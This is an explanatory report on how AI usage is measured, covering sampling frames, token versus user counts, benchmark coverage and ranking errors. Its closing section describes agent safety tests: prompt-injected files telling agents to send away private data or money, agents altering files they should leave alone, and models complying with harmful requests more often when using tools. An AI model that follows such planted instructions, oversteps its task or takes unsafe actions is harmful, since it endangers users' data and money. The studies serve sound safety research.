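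Anthropic also had Claude rate how much each session left to the model's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when making the same kinds of things, and the rest because they made different things. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet model, so the choice of model did not explain all of it. A company therefore could not learn how people use a coding agent by reweighting chats on the same subjects.

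The published figures still obscure some of the shift because of how they group usage and what they leave out. They combine chat and Cowork, so an outside researcher cannot separate conversations from office agents. The API figures cover only *first-party* traffic, which customers send directly to Anthropic, and omit requests that reach Claude through another company's service. Anthropic's page for the Index lists its last update as 26 June 2026. Later studies have been narrower, such as Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions.

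The tasks people used agents for also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. A sample of coding-agent sessions from October would therefore have represented April use poorly. The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person sends prompts as the work proceeds. Anthropic calls the use it excluded "a substantial share of activity" and says it has not yet developed a way to measure it. Leaving out these runs is a problem for safety purposes because nobody is watching them.

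### How much do agents do on their own?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how much independence people give to agents, using two sources with opposite weaknesses. The first was a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from the public API, each a single request by a model to use a tool, for example to run a command or send a message. The API serves thousands of customers with very different products, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same run, so it had to judge each one in isolation. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but nearly all the work is software engineering.

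The researchers timed each *turn* in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in people with different projects. A random sample of 1,000 turns would include only about one from this extreme group, so most spot checks would miss the change.

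Experienced users also gave Claude Code more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, but by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had replaced approving each step with watching and intervening. Because a fast-growing product always has many beginners, the average can stay steady while the habits of long-standing users change.

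About 80% of tool calls made through the API came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in very simple ones (87%). Claude made all these judgements from the text surrounding each call. The researchers found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for involvement as upper limits.

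The sample also had coverage problems. Several of the riskiest groups of calls, including apparent attempts to steal data, looked like security tests, which should not count as ordinary use. Anthropic also removes any group of actions with too few calls or customers to protect privacy, so the published results would omit a dangerous use that only two or three customers had adopted.

Because the researchers sampled tool calls, agents that make many calls count for more. Suppose 900 agents make 5 calls each and 100 make 500 each. The second group contains 10% of the agents but makes 92% of the calls. Anthropic points out this limitation, which affects the study's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of all tool calls. If each coding agent makes ten times as many calls as other agents, coding agents could make half of the calls while being only one in eleven agents.

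By contrast, the 0.8% figure rises when the unit is a whole run rather than a single call. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 8% of ten-call runs and 55% of hundred-call runs would include at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain products, such as those that email customers, which would make the share of runs lower, but nobody can work out the true share from isolated calls.

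### Counting users, sessions, tokens and hours

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, provides the clearest evidence of how much the unit of measurement matters. It compared the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, with Codex, its agent for coding and other work, over the 28 days to 11 June 2026. It measured how many people used Codex at all and what share of output tokens came from it. *Tokens* are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

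| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, the shift to agents is negligible when measured by share of users, but agents already produce about a sixth of output. These figures imply that the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. In organisations, the ratio was about ten.

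Even with tokens as the unit, Codex's average share depends on whether each person or each token counts equally. Among engineers with an organisation's account, Codex produced 26.8% of the typical engineer's tokens when every engineer counts equally, but 88.3% of all the tokens these engineers generated. For people in legal jobs, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. A manager asking how many engineers had changed the way they work would want something close to the first figure, while someone deciding where to look for faulty output would want the second.

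The distinction between agents and chat apps is also not clear. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. ChatGPT has far more users, so it could easily account for most turns that involve tools. If so, counting only Codex turns would miss many cases in which a model searched the web or ran code for someone.

Johnston and colleagues also report an increase in the difficulty of what people ask for. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, as estimated by a classifier, rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Tasks may well have become harder, but this measure also rises when people send more requests. If 1% of all requests were that long, someone who sent two requests in a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one long one,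 and someone who sent 30 would have a 26% chance. The sample came from individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so it leaves out organisations and people who refused.

Measuring AI use by time gives yet another result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. One person can run several agents at once, so a company can reach this ratio without hiring anyone. Employees of an AI company with cheap access to its best models are a poor sample of today's workers, although both developers describe their own staff as a possible preview of work elsewhere.

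The largest shift appears in data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts a response's tokens as agentic if the response ends with a tool call. By that definition, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 8.5% in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026.

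Use without tool calls grew almost sixfold in the last of those years, from 19.6 trillion tokens a month to 112 trillion, while agentic use grew about 200-fold, from 1.8 trillion to 371 trillion. An analyst who looked only at responses without tool calls would have seen a growing data set and no sign that its share of all tokens had fallen from 91.5% to 23.2%. Landline surveys lost coverage in a similar way, but much more slowly, and their sampling frame was also shrinking.

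Token counts overstate the shift in the number of pieces of work, because an agent commonly sends much of its earlier work back to the model at every step, and the same text is counted each time. Borri and colleagues also break down a sample of about 0.1% of OpenRouter's requests between June and October 2026 by type of task. Agent and coding tasks together took 66.5% of the tokens, but the average agent request used 48,282 tokens and the average coding request 61,007, against 9,477 for everything else. Dividing each group's tokens by its average per request shows that agent and coding tasks made up only about 26% of requests.

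A company should count users to estimate how many people a faulty agent could affect, and count runs or actions to estimate how often agents delete the wrong file. Token counts are a poor guide to either quantity, though they are a reasonable guide to computing costs. Problems arise when a company samples by one unit and reports the result as if it had sampled by another.

### What the ChatGPT and OpenRouter data exclude

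The best-known study of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025), covers only consumers. OpenAI described it as the largest study of consumer use to date, and it reported that most conversations concerned everyday tasks. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. The 26 October 2026 edition, *Signals individual data*, uses a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

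This exclusion can hide rapid change. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI said that the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts had continued in line with past trends. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold over the first five months of the same year. Both can be true, because work that moves to Codex is no longer counted in the consumer data. By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast.

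OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which accompanied the October edition, sorts messages into 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, but this added detail does not extend coverage beyond consumer use. An economist could use it to compare how consumers in France and Brazil use ChatGPT to prepare teaching materials. It would be a weak guide to programming, since many programmers use Codex or an employer's account, which the data leave out. The consumer data are more useful for tracking new kinds of user. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that people over 35 were becoming more active in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share of messages rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

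OpenRouter's data cover models from multiple developers and record requests that customers paid for rather than users' recollections. An earlier study, *State of AI* (2026), used 100 trillion tokens from the service to describe how people were building models into larger automated systems. The newer data set contains about two quadrillion tokens, with nearly five times as many from September 2026 alone as in the entire earlier study.

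This sample is still only about 2% of the world's token use. Its frame covers customers who chose to reach models through an intermediary, and it omits people who open ChatGPT or Claude.ai directly, as well as companies with their own contracts with a developer. Customers who want to switch between hundreds of models are probably more technical than most users, so 76.8% is likely to be too high for AI use as a whole. We can't tell by how much, because the other 98% could have almost any mix. The series is also volatile. Agents' share fell from 15.4% in May 2025 to 8.5% a month later, a change that a few large customers could have caused.

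The definition of an agentic token also causes both undercounts and overcounts. It excludes an agent's final response if the agent reports back in plain text, but includes a response that ends by calling a search tool, even if a person only asked a chat app for the weather.

Researchers outside the companies have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few developers hold most of the data on real use and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's records, collected the data for them, and left the analysis to them. This gives outsiders a say in the questions, but the sampling frame is still one company's traffic.

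### The people missing from company records

Anthropic's survey shows how exclusions build up even when a company starts from a random sample. The company began surveying randomly chosen Claude users in April 2026, and some did not respond. It then linked the answers to up to 20 of each person's sessions between mid-May and early June, and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 9,700 people remained.

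Anthropic set the five-session minimum to reduce sampling noise, since two or three sessions are weak evidence of a person's habits, but the rule also excluded occasional users. Personal conversations are more common among the newest Claude.ai users than among established ones, so if occasional users resemble newcomers, the survey probably overstates how much people use Claude for work.

Women made up 12% of the sample. They used Claude Code for a smaller share of their sessions than men in similar occupations did (by 6.3 percentage points), and a smaller share of their sessions were automated (by 7.3 points). If the target population were half women and these gaps held there, the sample would overstate the average share of automated sessions by about 2.8 points (0.38 × 7.3). Anthropic could correct this by giving women's answers more weight, because the sample includes about 1,200 women.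 It cannot do the same for people with fewer than five sessions, because the sample includes none. Half may also not be the right target. A study of current Claude users would need the proportion of women among those users, while a study of AI's effects on society would need the proportion in the whole population.

Roughly 30% of survey respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers. Managers were 23% of respondents and 7% of US workers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, apparently because managers use Claude mostly for other things. Inferring users' jobs from their conversations would therefore miss most of the managers. The survey corrected this error, although its own sample was unbalanced.

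Most people who use AI at work have jobs that are scarce in Claude's records. Surveys of the general population can show this because they start from a list of people rather than accounts, like the household interviews that exposed the landline gap. In 2025, 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, according to figures Anthropic quoted that September. Computing and mathematical workers would make up only a tenth of these users even if every such worker in the country used AI at work, yet their share of respondents to Anthropic's Claude survey is three times that. The comparison is rough because the Claude survey took place a year later and included other countries, but neither fact easily explains such a large difference.

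Children and teenagers are even harder to identify in usage data. Company records track accounts, so a child who uses a parent's account appears as an adult. OpenAI's breakdown by age includes only people who told ChatGPT their age, so it leaves out those who didn't and misclassifies those who lied. If a school builds a model into its own homework software, the model's developer may see one API customer rather than hundreds of pupils. A survey of children or their parents can count users whom the records miss or misclassify as adults. It would have to ask about specific products, since a child may not know that a homework helper runs on a language model.

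Population surveys also miss some AI use. They count people, so they don't count an automated process that runs overnight and sends 10,000 requests to an API. A survey could also record an employee as one user whether she types a question once a week or keeps five agents running all day. Surveys do capture many of the casual and young users who are missing from company records, but unattended agents can be counted only from their recorded activity.

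## How well do benchmarks match the tasks AI is given?

As people gave more work to agents, researchers built benchmarks for agents. A typical one gives a model a browser, a codebase or a folder of office files, sets it a task and checks the result. Researchers tend to choose tasks that they can describe in a paragraph and grade automatically, but much of what people ask agents to do can't be described that briefly or graded that way.

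### Benchmarks and the US labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the catalogue that Anthropic also uses. O\*NET groups occupations into 23 job families. The researchers gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and a list of O\*NET categories, and asked it to pick every category that applied. For example, preparing an adjusting journal entry is work for accountants, who are in the business and financial operations family. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed on the job family about 91% of the time.

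Computing and mathematics received by far the most benchmark tasks, mostly programming, although Wang and colleagues put these occupations at only 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the matches and law 0.3%, even though the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital rather than physical. They suggest that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and verify.

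The 7.6% is probably too high, since Anthropic's figure for the same occupations was 4%. O\*NET splits some occupations that the employment statistics treat as one, so Wang and colleagues may have counted some workers more than once. A lower figure would make the imbalance larger.

The benchmark shares also depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. To save money, the researchers labelled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, and stopped sampling from a large benchmark once new tasks added few new categories. Three benchmarks contain 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the labelled ones, so large benchmarks affect the reported shares much less than their size would suggest. The shares also aren't weighted by influence, which means a benchmark that every developer quotes counts no more than an obscure one with as many labelled tasks.

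Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). This measure is generous because a single task is enough to cover a family. Law counts as covered with about 58 matches.

The study's target population is the US labour market, which suits claims about how much human work AI could do but not claims about how models perform in current use. Computing tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of Anthropic's API traffic in late 2025, so a benchmark collection dominated by programming is closer to actual AI use than to employment. A collection that matched employment exactly would contain far too little programming to represent how people use Claude.

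### Benchmarks and recorded use

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, took recorded AI use as the target instead. They began with a survey of Danish workers, taking the tasks that ChatGPT could plausibly do in half the time and sorting them by hand into six capabilities. They then assigned one or more of these capabilities to each of the 100 most common tasks in an Anthropic data set of over four million Claude.ai prompts. Those 100 tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts.

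Of this use, 65.1% involved technical assistance, 58.9% reviewing work, 25.5% generating text or ideas, 16.6% finding information, 16.6% summarising, and 4.0% structuring data, such as reformatting a list of references. The categories overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Miller and Tang compared the six capabilities with about 20 benchmarks that seven AI developers quoted when they released models, and found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

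Benchmarks cover part of the 58.9% of use that involves reviewing work. Miller and Tang count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and several coding benchmarks test it. The gap is clearer for tasks such as commenting on the tone of an email, but the published percentages do not separate these tasks from software correction. The sorting also relies on the judgement of two people, and the data come from one company's chat service and predate most of the growth in agents.

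Both studies show that benchmarks contain the wrong mix of tasks for some purposes. Neither measured how models perform on the missing tasks, so they can't show how large the coverage bias is.

### Errors in level and errors in rank

A benchmark score can mislead in two ways. An *error in level* is a difference between a model's score and its success rate in the target population. An *error in rank* occurs when the benchmark puts two models in the wrong order. Errors in level do not always produce errors in rank.

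Suppose a benchmark covers half of a company's work. Model A succeeds on 80% of the covered tasks and model B on 76%. If they succeed on 60% and 56% of the uncovered tasks, their overall success rates are 70% and 66%. The benchmark overstates both by 10 points, but the company would still choose the better model. If B instead succeeds on 66% of the uncovered tasks, its overall rate is 71%, and the benchmark ranks the models in the wrong order. This happens only if the drop in success from covered to uncovered tasks is larger for the higher-scoring model, by enough to outweigh its lead on the benchmark.

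Both kinds of error are measurable if someone runs the same models on the benchmark and on tasks closer to practice.

### Tasks built from terminal recordings

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built such tasks from asciinema, a website where programmers share text recordings of their terminal sessions. A language model inferred the programmer's goal from each recording and wrote an instruction that stated it without revealing the commands. The model also extracted a clean version of the programmer's solution. An agent then rebuilt the software environment needed to run the solution.

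The agent also wrote tests to check whether the goal had been reached. The tests were accepted only if they passed after the full solution and failed when the solution was incomplete or nothing had been done. Of 80,870 recordings, 9,492 passed the initial filters, 5,035 had an environment that the agent could rebuild, and 1,530 became finished tasks. Three of the researchers compared 150 of these tasks with the original recordings and judged 90.7% faithful to the programmer's intent.

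The tasks use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench, the expert-written benchmark. For the main comparison, Chu and colleagues selected 200 tasks, checked them by hand and ran eight leading models from spring 2026 on them. The models scored between 49.0% and 62.5%, compared with 57.0% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.5 fell from about 83% to 53.5% and dropped from first place to sixth. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), fell only from 66.7% to 57.5% and came second.

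The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.20, but eight models are too few to establish that Terminal-Bench is a poor predictor of which model does better on the recorded tasks. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Five of the eight models scored between 53.5% and 57.5% on the new tasks, and each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

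Some of the reshuffling could also come from differences in the harness. For the comparison, Chu and colleagues ran every model with the same harness on their own tasks, but took the Terminal-Bench scores from official reports. On their tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 45.0% and 62.5% depending on the harness. Excluding technical failures that occurred before the agent could start narrowed that range to 7.5 points.

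Failed attempts provide better evidence that the missing commands matter. In 55.3% of them, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the programmer had used. One agent spent 56 rounds building a DjVu document by hand when the tools for making one were already installed. These omissions do not prove that skipping the tools caused the failures, because even successful agents' commands had a median overlap of only 21.4% with the programmer's.

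The 200 tasks are not a random sample of terminal work either. Chu and colleagues deliberately favoured longer tasks and specialised tools, which probably lowered the scores. Their filters had already removed sessions that used text editors such as vim, depended on Windows or proprietary software, or consisted mainly of looking around. The recordings were mostly planned demonstrations that programmers chose to publish. The sampling frame contains real work but leaves out much of what programmers do in a terminal, including most of the confused debugging they might want help with.

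### The same tasks in users' words

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) changed the requests in two versions of the benchmark SWE-bench but kept the tasks the same. SWE-bench gives a model a codebase and a report from the website GitHub describing a bug or missing feature, then runs tests on the model's changes. These reports are often detailed because their writers want strangers to be able to act on them, and people write differently to their own coding agents.

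To compare real requests with the benchmark's problems, Kim and colleagues took the opening requests from a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions with coding agents and kept the 718 that clearly asked for a software task. In 88% of these, the user stated the problem and gave little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark's problems. The real requests were also mostly casual in tone, while the benchmark's were mostly formal.

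The researchers then had GPT-5.4 divide each benchmark problem into types of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, and rewrite them in the style of real requests. This produced 381 tasks, each with several versions that had the same correct solution. In the main test, each request contained only as much information as users typically gave.

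| Model | Original wording | Realistic wording | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average, but the ranking barely changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second and the other six models stayed in the same order, so only 2 of the 21 pairs switched places. The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Even the switch between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant change of 3.7 points in the gap between them, but the averages in the table imply a change of only 1.5 points.

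The different versions of each task also show what caused the drop. Changing the style while keeping all the information had no consistent effect, so a benchmark with casual but complete requests would not have revealed the problem. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the success rate on bug fixes by 8.0 points on average, whereas leaving out reproduction steps and details of the user's system made little difference. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature.

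The true error in level could be smaller than 6.4 points. A real user who gets the wrong fix can explain what they wanted, but the models in this test got only one request. A vague request may also have several reasonable solutions, while the tests accept only those that match the original report. The study did not include the strongest models, which may be better at working out what a user left unsaid.

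### When rankings stay the same

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) provides further evidence that rankings can stay similar when the tasks change. The researchers built 240 tasks that test how an agent behaves in a small team, for example when a colleague pushes for an unsafe shortcut. They adapted 94 of the tasks from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 from existing benchmarks and data sets.

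The benchmark has 160 public tasks and 80 private ones. The two sets ranked models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.87. τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, so about 94% of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. The average difference between a model's two scores was 2.7 points.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on which tasks the researchers published. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because both sets came from the same process and contained the same proportions of eight kinds of teamwork problem. Even a task that starts from a real record is not a sample of practice, because every task has an outcome that code can check and includes a scripted teammate who chooses from prepared lines.

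The scores changed much more when Wu and colleagues changed the teammate's behaviour. All the models did well in teams where nothing went wrong. When a teammate created a problem, scores fell by 20.2 points (Gemini 4 Argon) to 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro). A benchmark with only co-operative teammates would overstate how well every model does in difficult teams, and would do so more than twice as much for some models as for others.

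The mix of problems also affects which model ranks first. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score almost the same overall, at about 76.6 and 76.5. Astra passes 94% of the tests of keeping a team on track, against Argon's 67%, while Argon passes 98% of the tests of taking over flawed work, against Astra's 84%. The overall score weights all eight kinds of problem equally, but a company whose agents mostly take over flawed work would have reason to prefer Argon.

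Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a similar split on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Neither ranking is wrong, since they measure different things. But a software company that used the overall ranking to choose a coding agent would put the two models in the wrong order.

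### Were benchmarks ever meant to represent use?

Many benchmark builders would reply that they were trying to measure the limits of what models can do, not to sample everyday use. Ordinary requests are an inefficient way to find those limits. Suppose two models succeed on the same 95% of ordinary requests. A random sample of 200 requests would contain only about ten that either model failed. Two hundred hard tasks would distinguish the models much better.

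Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that people tracking the most advanced models should test them in the fields where they will matter most. They consider it a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP or by O\*NET categories, because they expect the effects of AI to be very uneven and because many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

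This is a reasonable choice of target population, but others were possible. Kan and colleagues say they worked with specialist data providers to make the tasks "truly representative of their respective domains". A GDPx score for finance is therefore meant to describe work in finance, so the usual questions about coverage apply to the finance tasks. The analysis firm that publishes GDPx has an interest in its success.

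The defence works best for claims about ability. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can solve that problem, however rarely users ask it to. A benchmark of hard tasks can also help people choose a model for easier work, just as an entrance exam can help a university choose students without resembling their coursework. But both are useful for this only if their results predict later performance. The evidence for that in AI is mixed. The ranking of models was stable when Kim and colleagues reworded the same tasks, but much less so when Chu and colleagues changed the tasks.

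A benchmark can understate or overstate an AI model's success rate in everyday use. Testing only hard tasks tends to make the model look worse than it is, while giving it unusually complete instructions tends to make it look better. These effects may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the benchmark by how much. Gans's model also allows errors in either direction.

Developers use benchmark scores to support claims about practice. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model brought large efficiency gains in "real knowledge-work tasks". Its evidence was a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, in which Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and an earlier model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This is strong evidence of progress on OSWorld 2.0, but whether office workers save a similar proportion of their time depends on how closely their tasks resemble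 the benchmark's.

A benchmark that ranks models correctly can still lead to a bad decision if it misstates how often they succeed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best of Kim and colleagues' seven models at fixing bugs under both wordings, but its success rate fell from 59.4% with the original wording to 49.0% with the realistic one. Suppose, using invented figures, that each correct fix saves a firm $40 and each incorrect one wastes $40 of an engineer's time. The firm would expect to gain about $7.50 per bug based on the original score, but lose 80 cents based on the realistic one. Since even the best model would lose money, the firm should not use any of the seven for this job.

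### Benchmarks of economic value

Some newer benchmarks aim to represent paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them for Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | 30% |
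| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written by experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

In February, estimates of how much paid digital work AI could do ranged from 4% to 74% across the three benchmarks. Models have improved since then, but the benchmarks still measure different things. For the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, human experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, while for APEX-Agents, a language model checks the work against a list of required facts.

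Part of the difference comes from how tasks were selected. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, but only ones whose results a judge can assess by looking or listening. It therefore consists largely of design, animation, video and music, which models were weak at. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less like ordinary work this made them. GDPval covers the widest range of occupations, but it either supplies the necessary background in a tidy package or leaves the model to find it on the web.

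All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of results. An employee would usually ask what the client wanted, show a draft, and know something about the company's policies and history. APEX-Agents has folders containing duplicates and files from unrelated projects, and in this respect it is the most like an office. Brand and Burnham conclude that AI should become more useful as scores rise, but that even a perfect score would not show that it could do a whole job. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time assigning and checking them.

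Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models had to gather context and use tools, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. This score doesn't measure the share of tasks they completed, because a research plan that meets two thirds of the criteria may still be unusable. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results in *AI adoption and use*, models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts.

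The two models that did best on Epoch's work also ranked first and second on its index of benchmarks, so on this evidence the benchmarks had identified the best models, though they had not shown whether those models were good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the trial in November with six models, including the two then leading the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

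Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results can overstate how useful AI is in practice. Builders often design benchmarks to show progress over earlier models, not to compare AI with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, which is a coverage problem. Developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself, which is a measurement problem that would remain even if the benchmark's tasks perfectly represented real work.

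Epoch's trial also has a narrow sampling frame. It covers the work of one small research organisation, graded by people who know exactly what they want, so it provides little evidence of how the same models would do in a hospital or a law firm. This hardly matters for Epoch's own decisions, because its work is the target population.

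## What do safety tests and red teams miss when models get tools and new users?

A chat safety test usually samples prompt-reply pairs. A tester sends a harmful request, such as a question about how to forge a document, and a judge decides whether the model refused. The sampling frame is a list of prompts, and a failure is text that someone would still have to act on to cause harm.

An agent's run contains much more than a prompt. Suppose someone asks an agent to settle last month's expenses. The agent searches the person's email, opens receipts that other people sent, edits a spreadsheet and sends the result to a manager. This may take 30 steps, each depending on the ones before. If the agent deletes the wrong file or sends out a colleague's bank details, the harm is done before anyone reads its final message. A list of prompts leaves out the files, inboxes and permissions that determine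 how such a run ends.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested agents on three kinds of task. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse. In others, the request is harmless, but a file that the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction to send away private data or money. In the rest, nobody intends any harm. For example, a user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file without noticing that one contains a password. Only the openly harmful requests resemble a chat safety test. A model that refused everything would pass those tasks but fail the others, because the institutes counted an outright refusal there as a failure.

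Agents can also do lasting damage while doing what the user asked. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,600 everyday tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and messages, and checked whether they left all unrelated files unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 59.3% of the tasks, but it completed only 49.2% of all tasks without altering a file it should have left alone. About one in six of its successes came with an unwanted change, compared with about two in five for Llama 3.3 70B. A test made up of harmful prompts would not have included these requests, because they were ordinary office work.

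### The same requests with and without tools

A chat test can underestimate how often models with tools will fail to refuse openly harmful requests. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to 11 models with and without tools. Each request combined text with an image, and the tools let the model zoom in, label objects, read printed text or run code on the image. On average, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of requests without tools and 38.0% with them. The rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks, with average increases ranging from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

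These tools only helped the models examine a picture, and the models still responded with a written answer. When the researchers swapped the zoom tool for a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate stayed at about 34%, which suggests that calling a tool matters more than what it returns. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced the failures, so some failures may occur because the request has less influence on the answer as tool results accumulate. Failures were also more common in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence. A model that refuses immediately doesn't need to call a tool, so the number of calls may partly reflect whether the model was already complying with the request.

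In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied models' actions instead of their answers. They wrote chat and tool versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five open-weight models on them. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected patient data.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
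|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

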